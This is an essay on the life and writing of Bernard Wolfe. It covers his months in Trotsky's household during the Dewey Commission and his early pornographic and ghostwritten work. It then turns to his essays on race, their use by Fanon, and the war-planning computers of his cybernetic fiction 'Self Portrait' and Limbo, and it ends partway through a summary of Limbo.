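# Bernard Wolfe: from Trotsky's household to the novelist of cybernetics

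## Yale, Trotskyism and eight months with Trotsky, 1915–1939

Bernard Wolfe (1915–1985) was an American novelist and magazine writer who worked as a young man for the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky. He is remembered mostly for *Limbo* (1952), a satire set after a world war that computers had started and run. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Wolfe, Bernard*, ranks it as perhaps the finest science-fiction novel of ideas of the 1950s. *Limbo* was also one of the first novels to draw on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named and founded as a field in 1948.

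Wolfe came from New Haven, Connecticut, and entered Yale University there at sixteen. He earned a degree in psychology, in 1935 according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and in 1936 according to his Los Angeles Times obituary, *One-Time Pornographer and Aide to Trotsky*. The earlier year fits better because he turned sixteen at the end of August 1931, and four years from that autumn end in 1935. He then stayed for a few months of graduate study, which may explain the later date.

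At Yale he was already a Trotskyist, a communist who agreed with Trotsky that Joseph Stalin had betrayed the Russian Revolution. Raya Dunayevskaya, a Marxist writer who knew Wolfe in the 1930s, remembered him as an activist expounding Trotsky's views on campus in 1935. In the summer of 1936 he taught women trade unionists at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania. He also moved to New York and wrote for two Trotskyist periodicals, *The Militant* and *The New International*. An early article, "Criminology and Society", appeared in *The New International* in 1936, close to a contribution by Trotsky himself. The subject suited a psychology graduate turned Marxist. Early in 1937 Max Shachtman, a leader of the American Trotskyists and one of the magazine's two editors, sent the telegram that brought Wolfe to Mexico.

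### Trotsky's exile and the Moscow Trials

Trotsky had led the Red Army through the Russian civil war of 1918–1921 and then lost the struggle for power to Stalin, who expelled him from the Soviet Union in 1929. From abroad he tried to build a rival communist movement, the Fourth International. PBS's *A Short History of the New York Intellectuals* recounts that he won over some American intellectuals. He lived in Turkey, then France, then Norway. In 1936 the Norwegian government interned him, just when he needed to answer charges from Moscow. Mexico offered him asylum, and he crossed the Atlantic on an oil tanker, working on a book about the charges. He settled in Coyoacán, on the edge of Mexico City, in January 1937.

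The charges came from the first of the Moscow Trials, the show trials at which old Bolsheviks confessed to invented crimes. In August 1936 a court tried sixteen men, including Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who had helped lead the party under Lenin. All sixteen confessed to conspiring with Trotsky to murder Soviet leaders and were shot. Seventeen more men stood trial in January 1937, and thirteen of them had been executed by early February. These defendants also confessed to wrecking factories and railways and spying for Germany and Japan. Communist parties elsewhere defended the verdicts, as Israel Amter did in *The Trial of the Trotskyite Agents of Fascism* (1937), an article for the American party's monthly.

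In an article of June 1937, published in French in his *Œuvres* (1983), Trotsky, whom the prosecution treated as the head of the whole conspiracy, set out three versions of the accusation. Zinoviev and Kamenev had admitted in January 1935 to a secret wish to restore capitalism. The indictment of August 1936 gave the desire for power as their only motive. On 12 September 1936, when both men were dead, the party newspaper *Pravda* announced that they had meant to restore capitalism, and the defendants of January 1937 confessed to the same aim. Trotsky inferred that Stalin settled the charge first and that the secret police then obtained confessions to match.

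Trotsky's supporters in New York brought about an international commission of inquiry to test the accusations, known as the Dewey Commission after its chairman, the philosopher John Dewey. Some of its members travelled to Coyoacán in April 1937 and questioned Trotsky for about a week. They had to decide whether particular people had done what they were accused of, not whether Trotsky's politics were right.

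Much of the work was checking dates. For example, the prosecution claimed that Trotsky's son, Leon Sedov, was in Copenhagen in November 1932, during a visit by Trotsky. On 30 June 1937 Trotsky sent the Commission Sedov's exercise books from a technical college in Berlin, which the professors had stamped on 25, 26 and 27 November. On 29 June he had sent a list of six errors in his own testimony. In one that was not trivial, he had denied any contact, direct or indirect, with one of the men in the 1936 trial. But Sedov had met the man in Berlin in 1932, and Trotsky's bulletin had printed the reports on Soviet conditions that the man gave him. Trotsky conceded that one could call this indirect contact. By the end of 1937 the Commission had found Trotsky not guilty.

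### Wolfe in the household

The defence committee in New York had been looking for an English-speaking secretary for Trotsky. Arthur Mizener, a friend of Wolfe's who taught at Yale, provided the money, and Wolfe arrived in February 1937, aged twenty-one, about two months before the hearings. He worked as a secretary and guard, and as a liaison between the household and the Commission.

Wolfe was not a good secretary. The evidence is a letter Trotsky wrote in his defence, in French, on 27 June 1937 to Harold Isaacs, an American comrade. Trotsky had the impression that some people in New York thought Wolfe had failed in his duties, and that their written reproaches were hurting him. Trotsky protested and listed Wolfe's difficulties. Wolfe knew no Russian and learned languages with difficulty, as he had said on the day he arrived. He typed slowly and painfully. He had no idea how to keep an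 archive and no taste for it, at a time when the archive was Trotsky's main means of defence. The altitude seemed to sap his strength. His French was weak and his German weaker, so he could not follow when Trotsky, short of an English word while dictating, wanted to use a French or German one.

Trotsky went on to say that a secretary needs special abilities, just as a driver or a musician does, and that Wolfe had none of them. He thought Wolfe had other abilities that the movement could use and that were going to waste in Coyoacán. He blamed the mistake on Shachtman, who had cabled Wolfe to come without asking Trotsky and had then answered Trotsky's worries with assurances that proved wrong. Wolfe, he wrote, was the last person to blame, and around the time of the hearings had worked beyond his strength, like everyone in the house. Trotsky was writing to calm a quarrel and may have been generous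 about Wolfe's effort, but he had less reason to invent the failings.

The letter also suggests that Wolfe's "liaison with the Commission" was a smaller role than the phrase implies. On 30 June Trotsky told the Commission's secretary, Suzanne LaFollette, that apart from himself only two of his assistants, Jan Frankel and Jean van Heijenoort, knew the documents well enough to explain them. Wolfe probably handled the English correspondence and related practical business. In another letter that month, Trotsky said that the household's security fund was in a catastrophic state and that he would prepare a statement on it as soon as he could sit down with "Bernie".

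Despite the threat of attack, daily life there included discussion and leisure. In *Trotsky "Psychoanalyzed"*, Joseph Hansen (1959) recalled discussions with Trotsky organised by guards from several countries, classical music on the radio in the evenings and trips into the countryside. Hansen came to the house after Wolfe and had a motive to make it sound cheerful, since he was rebutting Wolfe's later picture of it, but he wrote from his own experience of living there.

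Wolfe left in August 1937, and by 11 September Trotsky was writing to him with news. His stay is usually given as eight months, a figure that goes back at least to an item in the trade journal *Publisher's Weekly* in February 1959, but from February to August is closer to seven. Wolfe later wrote about Trotsky's murder but did not witness it. He had been gone for about three years when an agent of Stalin's secret police attacked Trotsky in his study on 20 August 1940.

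### Kronstadt

While Wolfe was in Mexico, Trotsky also faced an older accusation from the left, over the crushing of the Kronstadt revolt. In March 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, a naval fortress on an island off Petrograd that had been a stronghold of the revolution in 1917, rose against the Bolshevik government. They wanted freely elected soviets, the workers' councils in whose name the Bolsheviks ruled, and relief for the peasants from grain seizures. Government troops crossed the frozen gulf and captured the fortress by storm. Trotsky was the minister in charge of the army. Anarchists and many socialists took Kronstadt as proof that the repression had begun under Lenin and Trotsky, well before Stalin.

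Wendelin Thomas put this to Trotsky directly. Thomas was a former Communist deputy in the German parliament who had broken with the party, and his membership of the Dewey Commission made him hard to ignore. He held that Bolshevism and Stalinism were fundamentally the same. Trotsky thought the matter irrelevant to the inquiry but replied on 6 July 1937, in the letter published as *The Questions of Wendelin Thomas* (1937).

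In defending the suppression, Trotsky wrote that the best of the sailors had long since left for the front and for posts across the country, leaving a "gray mass" without political education. These men, he said, demanded privileged rations in a starving country. They had cannon and battleships, and the revolution's enemies inside and outside Russia had at once taken up their cause, so he argued that their victory could only have led to counter-revolution, "entirely independent of the ideas the sailors had in their heads". Since they held the forts, he added, the government could put them down only by force.

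The point about rations is the weakest. The resolution that the sailors adopted at the start of the revolt asked for equal rations for all working people, with an exception for unhealthy trades. But Trotsky did not need this point. If the sailors' success would have let in the armies that the Bolsheviks had just spent three years fighting, a revolutionary government had a reason to stop the sailors whatever they wanted. This argument depends on a forecast about a victory that never happened, and on holding the sailors responsible for consequences they did not intend.

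Someone who had been reading about the Moscow Trials all spring might have found that reasoning familiar. In the June article Trotsky himself showed how Karl Radek, a Bolshevik journalist, had written in August 1936 that anyone who weakened confidence in Stalin was helping fascism, and how within months the prosecutor had turned this rhetoric into a criminal charge, with Radek among the accused. Trotsky's letter to Thomas contains a partial reply. He wrote that the revolution had called things by their right names and had no need of forgeries, whereas Stalin's officials forged to hide that they were defending the privileges of a minority. The difference is real, since nobody had invented the Kronstadt rising, but it only answers the charge that the Bolsheviks lied and doesn't settle whether they were right to shoot.

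Hansen describes a later conversation in which Trotsky said that he had stayed away from Kronstadt and left the affair to Zinoviev, who led the forces there. A year before the revolt, Trotsky had proposed easing the economic policy that helped to provoke it, but Lenin had opposed him. He still accepted political responsibility, because a member of a government should share the blame for what it does in its own defence. Hansen asked why he had left this distinction between personal and political responsibility out of an article on the revolt, and Trotsky answered that he had not wanted to seem evasive.

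### Back in New York

Dunayevskaya thought some of this had turned Wolfe against Trotsky at the time. In December 1985, two months after Wolfe's death, she wrote that Kronstadt had come up during the inquiry, that some people had not accepted Trotsky's stand, and that Wolfe too had grown dissatisfied with Trotsky's analysis; he then left Mexico to pursue a literary career.

Dunayevskaya was in a position to know, since under her earlier name, Rae Spiegel, she took part in a discussion with Trotsky on 11 August 1937, the month Wolfe left. She also had no obvious reason to favour Wolfe's version of events. She rejected his later idea that Trotsky felt guilty about Kronstadt and said that Wolfe was attributing his own views to Trotsky. But she was writing forty-eight years later, and she misremembered the Mexican hearings as lasting a year. Trotsky wrote in September 1937 that the hearings had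 not seriously touched on the morality of Bolshevism, so if Kronstadt was being discussed that summer, the subject came up through Thomas's letter and not the hearings. By the time Dunayevskaya wrote her notice, Wolfe had published *The Great Prince Died* (1959), a novel about Trotsky's murder with Kronstadt at its centre, which Hansen attacked. Just before she wrote it, a friend of Wolfe's had also sent her a long memorial that gave Kronstadt the most prominent place. She may well have been attributing Wolfe's later views to him as Trotsky's secretary in 1937.

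The surviving evidence from the time suggests that Wolfe was still inside the movement. He wrote to Trotsky in December 1937, and Trotsky answered warmly on 17 January 1938, asking for more news of the American unions. Trotsky replied much more coolly to Thomas the same day, refusing in his *Letter to Wendelin Thomas, January 17, 1938* to argue about Kronstadt in private. The public argument took place mostly in 1938. The dated texts in a collection by the American Trotskyist party, SWP (1973), start with the letter of July 1937, but nearly all the rest come from the following winter or later, when Wolfe was no longer in the house.

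Wolfe meanwhile went on reviewing books for the Trotskyist magazine *The New International*. His "Dos Passos' America" appeared in March 1938, "Red Fantasy" in April and "Premature Patriotism" in July. The July issue also printed an exchange on Kronstadt with two of Trotsky's critics, the writers Victor Serge and Dwight Macdonald, and a contributor could hardly have missed the dispute. Wolfe may have had doubts in Coyoacán, but he had not yet lost his place on the magazine because of them, and Trotsky's letter to Isaacs gives a plainer reason for his leaving the household, which is that he was in the wrong job.

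He also went to sea, though the sources again disagree, this time about when. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places two years in the merchant marine before his time with Trotsky, whereas the Los Angeles Times reports that he left Trotsky to join it. Two years at sea would hardly fit between his degree in 1935 and Mexico in February 1937, along with the graduate courses, the summer at Bryn Mawr and the article on criminology. Occasional voyages between 1937 and 1939, with reviews written ashore, fit much more easily.

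## Pornography, popular science and "Really the Blues", 1939–1950

In 1939 Wolfe moved to Greenwich Village, the bohemian quarter of lower Manhattan, and gradually drifted away from the Trotskyist movement. His Marxism lasted longer than his party life. In *Peeping*, an introduction to Wolfe's 1972 memoir, the novelist Jonathan Lethem (2016) still found it passionate and unresolved, and saw its influence even in how Wolfe thought about writing as labour. But Wolfe did not want to write the proletarian novels that he considered a Marxist writer's duty. In the Village he met Henry Miller, whose novels American customs officers seized as obscene, and the diarist Anaïs Nin. Through them he found his first professional writing job, producing pornographic novels for a rich man's private collection.

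### Eleven novels in eleven months

Nearly everything known about this job comes from Wolfe's memoir, *Memoirs of a Not Altogether Shy Pornographer*, which he wrote some thirty years later, partly to amuse. "In 11 months I wrote 11 novels", he recalled in a passage that the Los Angeles Times quoted in its obituary. Kirkus Reviews summarised the memoir a little differently, saying that he finished the first novel in two weeks, wrote four more, then wrote pornographic versions of the great books, and quit after eleven months with $10,000. Perhaps the rewritten classics bring the total to eleven.

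The pay is harder to reconcile, and Wolfe may have rounded a figure up. Penguin's *Memoirs of a Not Altogether Shy Pornographer* (2016), the publisher's description of the reissue, gives the rate as two dollars a page. To earn $10,000 at that rate, Wolfe would have had to write 5,000 pages, or about fifteen a day without a day off, though Trotsky had called his typing slow and painful. The eleven novels would then average more than 450 pages each, which is a lot if the first took two weeks.

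The customer's identity is also uncertain. Wolfe dealt with a go-between he calls "Barneybill Roster", apparently the New York rare-book dealer of the obituary, who sold leather-bound pornography under the table. Roster was supposedly buying for an Oklahoma oil millionaire, whom later accounts name as Roy Melisander Johnson, but the Kirkus Reviews notice raises the possibility that Roster was not acting for anyone else. Penguin's description sets the story in 1936, which can't be right, because it also places the job after Wolfe's time with Trotsky and after two other jobs, cataloguing the papers of the economist Irving Fisher and grinding drills, at which he was hopeless. The eleven months most likely fell between his move to the Village in 1939 and 1941, when he went to work for a newsreel company.

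Wolfe said that the job gave him "the work discipline of a professional writer". He learned to produce a steady amount every day, to a set length and against a deadline. He also took from it a theory of why people read, which he set out in an excerpt printed with Lethem's introduction. He argued that all fiction is peeping, because the writer picks some people, puts them in position and invites the reader to watch. Readers don't like to admit this, so critics help them save face by calling it humane curiosity. Pornography narrows the view to a keyhole, and because its readers are more uneasy, they need a loftier excuse, such as carrying on the work of Freud or D. H. Lawrence. Peeping itself is therefore the one subject a pornographer must avoid. Wolfe learned this when Roster accused him of having a dirty mind over a manuscript in which the characters did nothing but ogle one another.

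Wolfe was in his fifties and had been through psychoanalysis when he set out this theory in 1972, and he may not have thought anything like it as a young writer. But the idea that people find a respectable reason for an impulse they won't admit to already runs through the essays on race he published in 1949 and 1950.

### Science writing and other people's names

In 1941 Wolfe spent a few weeks as assistant night editor at Paramount Newsreel. In 1943 and 1944 he wrote articles on the science of the war for *Popular Science Monthly* and *Mechanix Illustrated*, and he eventually became editor of *Mechanix Illustrated*. Fable's author note, *Bernard Wolfe*, calls him a military correspondent for several science magazines, which seems to overstate his role. His first book under his own name, *How to Get a Job in the Aircraft Industry* (1943), was evidently meant for people looking for work in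 the war factories.

This work gave Wolfe, a psychology graduate who had failed at grinding drills, several years' practice in explaining new machinery to people without technical training. Although it did not make him a scientist or an engineer, it gave him much of what a novelist needs to write about computers.

His two other popular science books, *Plastics: What Everyone Should Know* (1945) and *Hypnotism Comes of Age* (1948 or 1949, depending on the source), are poor evidence of what he knew. Both carried Wolfe's name, but bibliographies credit the writing to Raymond Rosenthal, who shared a byline with Wolfe in *Cosmopolitan* in March 1947. Hypnotism, at least, was close to Wolfe's training. According to Lethem, Wolfe had once held a psychiatric fellowship at an institution in Middletown, Connecticut.

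### "Really the Blues"

Wolfe's limited reputation in the 1940s came from *Really the Blues* (1946), the life story of Mezz Mezzrow, which the two men produced together. Mezzrow, originally Milton Mesirow, was a Jewish clarinettist born in 1899 and from Chicago, who learned the saxophone in a juvenile prison. He spent his life among Black musicians and became addicted to opium. The Jewish Chronicle's *The Jew who's black, white and blues* credits his recovery to Hugues Panassié, a French jazz enthusiast who came to America in 1938 to record the older New Orleans style and wanted Mezzrow as his guide. Mezzrow returned to music before producing the book with Wolfe.

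Mezzrow is usually credited with the stories and Wolfe with the writing. The jazz critic John Litweiler described the collaboration this way in a reply to alocis (2008) in the forum thread *Really the Blues by Mezz Mezzrow*, and Lethem likewise calls Wolfe Mezzrow's amanuensis. This leaves open whose voice the reader is hearing. The whole book, including the dedication, is in Harlem slang, or "jive". The dedication, reprinted in Mystery*File's *Really the Blues* (2024), greets "all the hipsters, hustlers, and fly cats tipping along The Stroll". The slang was Mezzrow's everyday language. But Wolfe was just as fond of riffs and puns in his later prose, when he was no longer telling someone else's stories, so he probably did more than take dictation.

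It is also hard to tell how much of the book is true. The reviewer in The Syncopated Times' *Really The Blues by Mezz Mezzrow and Bernard Wolfe* warned that readers would have trouble separating fact from exaggeration and, at times, falsehood. A reader reviewing the book on LibraryThing's *Bernard Wolfe* page identifies some likely fabrications, including the story that Mezzrow and his friends invented the jam session. The Los Angeles Times called the book a novel.

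Mezzrow claimed that jazz belonged to Black Americans and that the white players of Chicago, himself included, had made an imperfect copy of it. He heard freedom in the improvised New Orleans style and thought that big bands and written arrangements were destroying it. According to the LibraryThing reviewer, by the mid-1940s Mezzrow had adopted the music, speech and manners of Black Americans and was convinced that he had become Black himself. This belief is in some tension with his claim about jazz, since a man who really had become Black would have no reason to call his own playing a copy.

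The book sold well and introduced many white readers to a world they knew nothing about. Penguin Random House's *Really the Blues* page quotes favourable reviews, including one in *The New Republic* by Bucklin Moon, who thought the book intense, sincere and honest, and said it made novels about jazz look phoney. More recent critics have seen the book as a forerunner of the Beat novels of the 1950s. The notice with the most practical effect for Wolfe was by Billy Rose, a Broadway showman who praised the book in his syndicated newspaper column, "Pitching Horseshoes", in October 1946 and hired Wolfe to ghostwrite the column in 1947.

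### The performer's mask

Wolfe did not share Mezzrow's faith. After *Really the Blues* he worked on a study of Black culture in America. He never published it as a book, but parts appeared as essays. One of them, "Ecstatic in Blackface: The Negro as a Song-and-Dance Man", came out in the *Modern Review* in January 1950. The LibraryThing reviewer dates the writing to 1947 and says that Wolfe wrote it for *Les Temps modernes*, the Paris monthly that Jean-Paul Sartre edited. If so, he was criticizing the premise of *Really the Blues* within about a year of its publication.

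Mezzrow had admired Black people for being natural, relaxed and spontaneously joyful, but Wolfe thought that much of what Mezzrow admired was a performance. White audiences pay to see an "authentic" Black entertainer, by which they mean one who fits their existing idea of Black people. The more they insist on this, the more the performer has to act out that idea. The white listener then takes the act for the real thing and may, like Mezzrow, try to copy it.

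Wolfe thought Black performers had once partly believed in the image, but now believed in it less and less and increasingly put it on for effect. In his view, most Black art came from the zone "where the mechanical fades into the willful", where a reflex turns into a choice. He predicted that if this change ever ran its course, performers would drop the image and new kinds of art would follow. The LibraryThing reviewer points out that bebop, a difficult new jazz whose musicians had little interest in pleasing white dancers, was emerging at the time.

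The argument works well against Mezzrow but is much weaker as an account of Black music, because it considers only white audiences. Musicians in Chicago and Harlem also played for Black dancers and for one another, and a theory of masks worn for white people explains little about those performances. Wolfe also claimed to know what performers felt about their own act, but their own testimony would be better evidence of that.

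### The malevolent rabbit

The other essay, "Uncle Remus and the Malevolent Rabbit", remained known for longer because Frantz Fanon quoted it at length in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), his classic book on the psychology of colonial racism. Fanon, a young psychiatrist from Martinique, read Wolfe in French. *Les Temps modernes* published the essay as "L'oncle Rémus et son lapin" in May 1949, two months before the English version appeared in the American magazine *Commentary*. The French journal had already covered Black America. According to Richards (2011), in *Fanon as Reader of African American Folklore*, its 1946 double issue on the United States included long extracts from *Black Metropolis*, a study of Black Chicago.

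Wolfe started from the smiling Black faces on American food packets, such as Aunt Jemima and Uncle Ben, and asked why white customers found them so reassuring. He quoted the anthropologist Geoffrey Gorer, who had observed that whites kept Black people obedient by fear and force and still required them to look friendly. Whites therefore demanded the grin and then treated it as freely given, and Wolfe wondered what it was hiding.

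Wolfe traced the grin back to Uncle Remus, the kindly old former slave in the books of Joel Chandler Harris, a white Georgia journalist of the late nineteenth century. Remus tells a small white boy the tales of Brer Rabbit, which Harris had collected from Black storytellers. The tales are far from kindly. In one, the rabbit boasts to some ladies that Brer Fox is his riding horse. He pretends to be ill and persuades the fox to carry him, then to wear a saddle and bridle so that the rabbit won't fall off. As they pass the ladies' house, the rabbit spurs him. Wolfe thought the rabbit represented the slave, and he read the stories as revenge.

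This left Wolfe to explain why white readers loved stories in which they lost. His answer was masochism. Harris stammered and was miserable in company, and he envied Black people the ease he imagined they had. Wolfe wrote that Harris "sought the Negro's love, and pretended he had received it" in Remus's smile, and that he also sought Black people's hatred in the rabbit and enjoyed it, perhaps as a punishment for not being Black himself. Wolfe extended the diagnosis to the white South and to much of white America. He was already explaining social life by a hidden appetite for suffering before he went into analysis in 1950 with Edmund Bergler, the psychoanalyst whose theory of "psychic masochism" he later used in his fiction.

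White Southerners liked to say that the tales had come from Africa. Wolfe also argued in the essay that this let them avoid blame, since if the stories were African they could not be about the plantation. He explained the South's racial theories in the same way, in a passage that Fanon quotes. In his account, slave-owners who were Christians and democrats felt guilty, so they decided that Black people were unchangeable by nature. They could then blame the slaves' condition on the slaves' ancestors, and nobody in America had to answer for it. Wolfe would say something similar in *Limbo* about people who let a computer run a war.

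The essay is shaky as literary history. Wolfe treats one unhappy journalist with a stammer as representative of a whole region. He also thought the tales descended from medieval European stories of Reynard the Fox, which slaves might have picked up from French planters. By his own reasoning, a French origin would excuse the plantation as much as an African one. Neither excuses it, because people can take an old story from anywhere and tell it about their masters. Wolfe also played down the evidence for African survivals that the anthropologist Melville Herskovits had collected to refute the racist belief that Black Americans had no culture of their own.

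Richards compared the two versions and found that the French one had more Freud but left out Reynard and the discussion of Herskovits. René Guyonnet, the translator, also moved the scenery to Europe, turning persimmon trees into plum trees. Richards thinks these changes protected French readers from noticing that the analysis might apply to their own colonies.

### What Fanon took from Wolfe

Fanon first quoted Wolfe in a footnote to a bitter joke, in which St Peter asks three men at the gate of heaven what they want most. The white man asks for money and the man of mixed race asks for fame. The Black man says, with a wide smile, that he is just carrying these gentlemen's bags. The footnote quotes Wolfe's description of such smiles as a gift that white people have arranged to receive.

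Fanon borrows more in the chapter on psychopathology, where he follows Wolfe's account of Harris almost step by step. He accepts that white Americans admire the rabbit because they unconsciously want to be hurt, and that they defend themselves against this knowledge by treating the stories as harmless. He also repeats Wolfe's point that white readers chose to buy bestselling novels in which Black men attacked white men or slept with white women, and that the grin made these books less threatening.

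Fanon then tried to improve on Wolfe's theory, which explained the masochism mainly by envy. He suggested that it began with white violence against Black people. A democratic culture condemns such violence, so the aggressor feels guilty, and the guilt turns his aggression back on himself. Fanon conceded that this was not masochism in the textbook sense, but his account is still an improvement because it starts from what white people had done rather than from one author's temperament. In a footnote he listed white "hot-jazz" bands and white blues singers among the people who identify with those they oppress, a description that fits Mezzrow very well.

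Richards argues that the debt went deeper and that Fanon built two chapters on the riding-horse tale, with himself as the rabbit and Sartre as the fox. Sartre had written a patronising preface to an anthology of Black poets. Fanon closes one chapter astride Nothingness ("à cheval", literally "on horseback"), plainly a pun on the title of Sartre's most famous book, *Being and Nothingness*. The allusion to the horse is more doubtful, since "à cheval" is also the ordinary French for straddling anything.

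## Cybernetics, "Self Portrait" and "Limbo", 1950–1952

Wolfe combined his knowledge of new machines with his interest in masochism in *Self Portrait* (1951), a story for the magazine *Galaxy Science Fiction*, and in *Limbo*, which Random House published in 1952. Both are about a computer that plans wars and people who have reasons to want such a computer.

"Self Portrait" was Wolfe's first science fiction. SFF Remembrance (2025), a review blog, treats *Limbo* as an expansion of the story's themes. Wolfe may have developed the two together, since *Limbo* runs to some 400 pages and appeared the next year, so it was probably well under way when *Galaxy* printed the story in November 1951.

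### From chess to war

In "Self Portrait", set in 1959, a computer engineer called Len Ellsom gets drunk in a bar and explains how his secret project came about. Two refugee mathematicians, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out a theory of games that covered everything from tossing pennies to chess. Norbert Wiener concluded from it that a computing machine could play better-than-average chess. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out to build one, and in 1955, with Ellsom's help, it beat the world champion at every game for four hours. The generals in Washington thought of war as the most complicated game of all, by now too complex for human brains to direct, so they ordered a better chess machine that could run a manoeuvre, then a campaign and perhaps eventually a world war.

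Much of this was true, apart from the victory and the order. In a note in *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that a machine looking two or three moves ahead would probably beat a careless player and lose to a good one, which would make it about as good as most people. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon explained how such a machine could choose its moves. It would follow the possible moves and replies a few turns ahead and score each resulting position, mainly by the pieces left on the board. Then it would pick the move that left it best off if the opponent always made the strongest reply. Shannon also listed other uses for this kind of work, including strategic decisions in simplified military operations. Wiener took up the suggestion in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and called it an imminent danger, because the theory of games had already impressed Washington.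 Wolfe found the step from chess to war in the work of Wiener and Shannon and supposed that someone had taken it.

Shannon was careful to say "simplified". Unlike generals, chess players take turns, see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning. Game theory does deal with hidden information, as in poker, but skill at chess is poor evidence that a machine could cope with an enemy it can't see. Ellsom doesn't mention this difficulty, though Wolfe later joked about it in *Limbo*.

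Wolfe acknowledged his debt to Wiener in the novel's afterword, "Author's Notes and Warnings". In a 1985 introduction, reprinted in *Limbo* (2016) alongside one by Harlan Ellison, the critic David Pringle lists the other debts as Max Weber, Dostoevsky, Freud and, to his surprise, the science-fiction writer A. E. van Vogt. *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo* (Laz, 2012) quotes more of the afterword, in which Wolfe called the book "a grab bag of ideas" from the middle of the century. He was satirising 1950, and wrote that he hadn't "the slightest idea" what 1990, the year of the novel's setting, would look like.

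No source shows when Wolfe first read Wiener. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), a study of cybernetics and literature with a chapter on *Limbo*, Hayles reports that the novel's afterword names *Cybernetics*. She thinks Wolfe "probably" also read Wiener's 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and a detail in "Self Portrait" makes this close to certain. The story's narrator has made his name with robot moths, which seek light, and robot bedbugs, which avoid it, and he has shown that they develop two kinds of tremor found in human patients. Wiener's book describes a small machine that could act as either a "moth" or a "bedbug" and that produced the same two tremors. The description is in the chapter that discusses Shannon's military suggestion. Wolfe had most likely read that chapter by the autumn of 1951, but he could have first encountered cybernetics at any time in the three years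 before.

### The diary of an informer

The story is the diary of Oliver Parks, an ambitious engineer. In October 1959 he joins the Institute for Advanced Cybernetics Studies at Princeton, which has taken over the institute where Einstein worked and got rid of the poets and Egyptologists. Parks wants to work on the secret strategy machine, but the director puts him in charge of artificial limbs. His test subject is Kujack, a soldier who lost both legs to a land mine in Korea.

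Parks is a fool about people, but his reasoning about the job is sound. Computer builders copy a single function of the brain, such as arithmetic, and their machine can be as big as they like. An artificial leg has to fit into the space of a leg and do everything a leg does, including feeling pain and responding to the brain. After twenty-five failed models, Parks gives up on the nerves. He builds a motorised leg that Kujack controls with push-buttons, and gives the hopeless half of the problem to his assistant, Goldweiser. He notes that some people will be snide enough to say he picked a Jew as a potential scapegoat.

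Ellsom has been drinking for three years because his own machine frightens him. His friend Steve Lundy, a well-read drifter in Greenwich Village, has guessed what the institute is building. Lundy calls it Emsiac, after ENIAC, the American military computer unveiled in 1946, and assumes that every industrial country will soon have one. When a crisis comes, each side's Emsiac will calculate the best date for war, and equally good machines will arrive at the same date. On that day crowds will gather round the machines in both capitals for speeches and choral singing, and then withdraw. Scientists will fly over and drop all their country's atom and hydrogen bombs on the machines. Then everyone will go home and build new machines and new bombs for the next "International Mushroom Day".

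Lundy jokes that governments could have all the planning, expense and ceremony of a war without killing anybody. Parks objects that a country might destroy one Emsiac for show and keep another hidden, which would be a good objection if Lundy were proposing a disarmament treaty.

Ellsom and Kujack later invent the opposite scheme, which keeps the casualties and drops the fighting. They complain that war is a steamroller that flattens people without consulting them, so people can feel like victims. Under their scheme, the Emsiacs would work out how many dead, blinded and legless each side should expect, and each country would call for volunteers. Ellsom calls this "Marx corrected by Freud", with injuries going to each person according to "his masochistic need".

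Parks has meanwhile told the director that Ellsom drinks, talks too much and keeps odd company. When Ellsom fails to return after Thanksgiving, the director calls in security agents, who arrest him and Lundy at Lundy's flat. Parks then testifies that Ellsom discussed the secret project with three people, one of them Parks himself. He asks in his diary why Ellsom had to put him "in this ethical spot". The agents want Kujack too, but Parks has them wait until Kujack has kicked a football ninety-three yards for the newsreels. By the end Parks expects a place on the strategy project and has a date with the woman who once left him to follow Ellsom to New York.

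Hayles connects the denunciation with McCarthyism, the hunt for communists then taking place in the United States. Wolfe was also thinking of the Moscow Trials. Lundy fought for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War until he asked about the trials. He fled because comrades who asked such questions were dying, some shot in the back.

Like Wolfe, Lundy lived in the Village, turned against Stalin's communism, went to sea now and then and admired Wiener, whose books he knows by heart. The likeness is an inference, and it has limits. Unlike Wolfe, Lundy studied philosophy in Chicago and fought in Spain. Ellsom shares Wolfe's slang, puns and love of Louis Armstrong. Wolfe seems to have put parts of himself into both of the men whom Parks helps to ruin.

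In all this Parks obeys the director, the security men and his own ambition, not a computer, and he then blames Ellsom for making him inform. The habit of blaming others is therefore already in the story, but nobody yet uses Emsiac as the excuse.

### Psychic masochism

Edmund Bergler, Wolfe's analyst since 1950, was a Freudian who thought that everyone unconsciously wishes to suffer. In *The Basic Neurosis* (1949) he described three steps in this "psychic masochism". People first unconsciously provoke someone into refusing or hurting them. They then hit back in what they take to be self-defence. Finally they feel sorry for themselves and, unconsciously, enjoy it. Bergler traced the pattern to infancy. In the version that Wolfe used, as Hayles summarises it, a baby boy is outraged to discover that his mother is separate from him and that the world is not an extension of his body.

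Psychoanalysts have long since abandoned the theory, as Ryder notes in *EMSIAC Wars* (2020), an article on *Limbo*. It is almost impossible to refute, because Bergler could treat any sincere complaint as a further symptom. But it had an obvious attraction for a former Trotskyist, because it offered a reason why people might help to build a power that hurts them, when a Marxist would expect them to resist it. Ryder repeats a point by Wolfe's biographer, Carolyn Geduld, that many radicals of the time moved from Marx to Freud after Stalin disillusioned them.

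### The joke that became a creed

In *Limbo* the machines run the war. Each side has an EMSIAC, now spelled in capitals, which sends orders to its forces by ticker tape. Dr Martine, an American brain surgeon, repairs the wounded and keeps a satirical notebook. EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, summarises part of the notebook as an imaginary conversation with a maimed bomber pilot. In October 1972 Martine steals a plane, smashes the device that prints EMSIAC's orders and escapes to an uncharted island in the Indian Ocean.

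Martine returns in 1990 to a much smaller America, where the ruling creed is Immob, short for "immobilization". Its male followers have their arms and legs amputated so that they can't fight, and a man's standing rises with the number of limbs he has given up. Martine finds out that the creed comes from his own notebook. In it he had written the joke that Ellsom and Kujack make in "Self Portrait", and the passage Laz quotes has the steamroller, the volunteers and "Marx corrected by Freud" in almost the same words. Helder, a fellow surgeon who doesn't understand sarcasm, found the notebook, took it as a plan for peace and became president.

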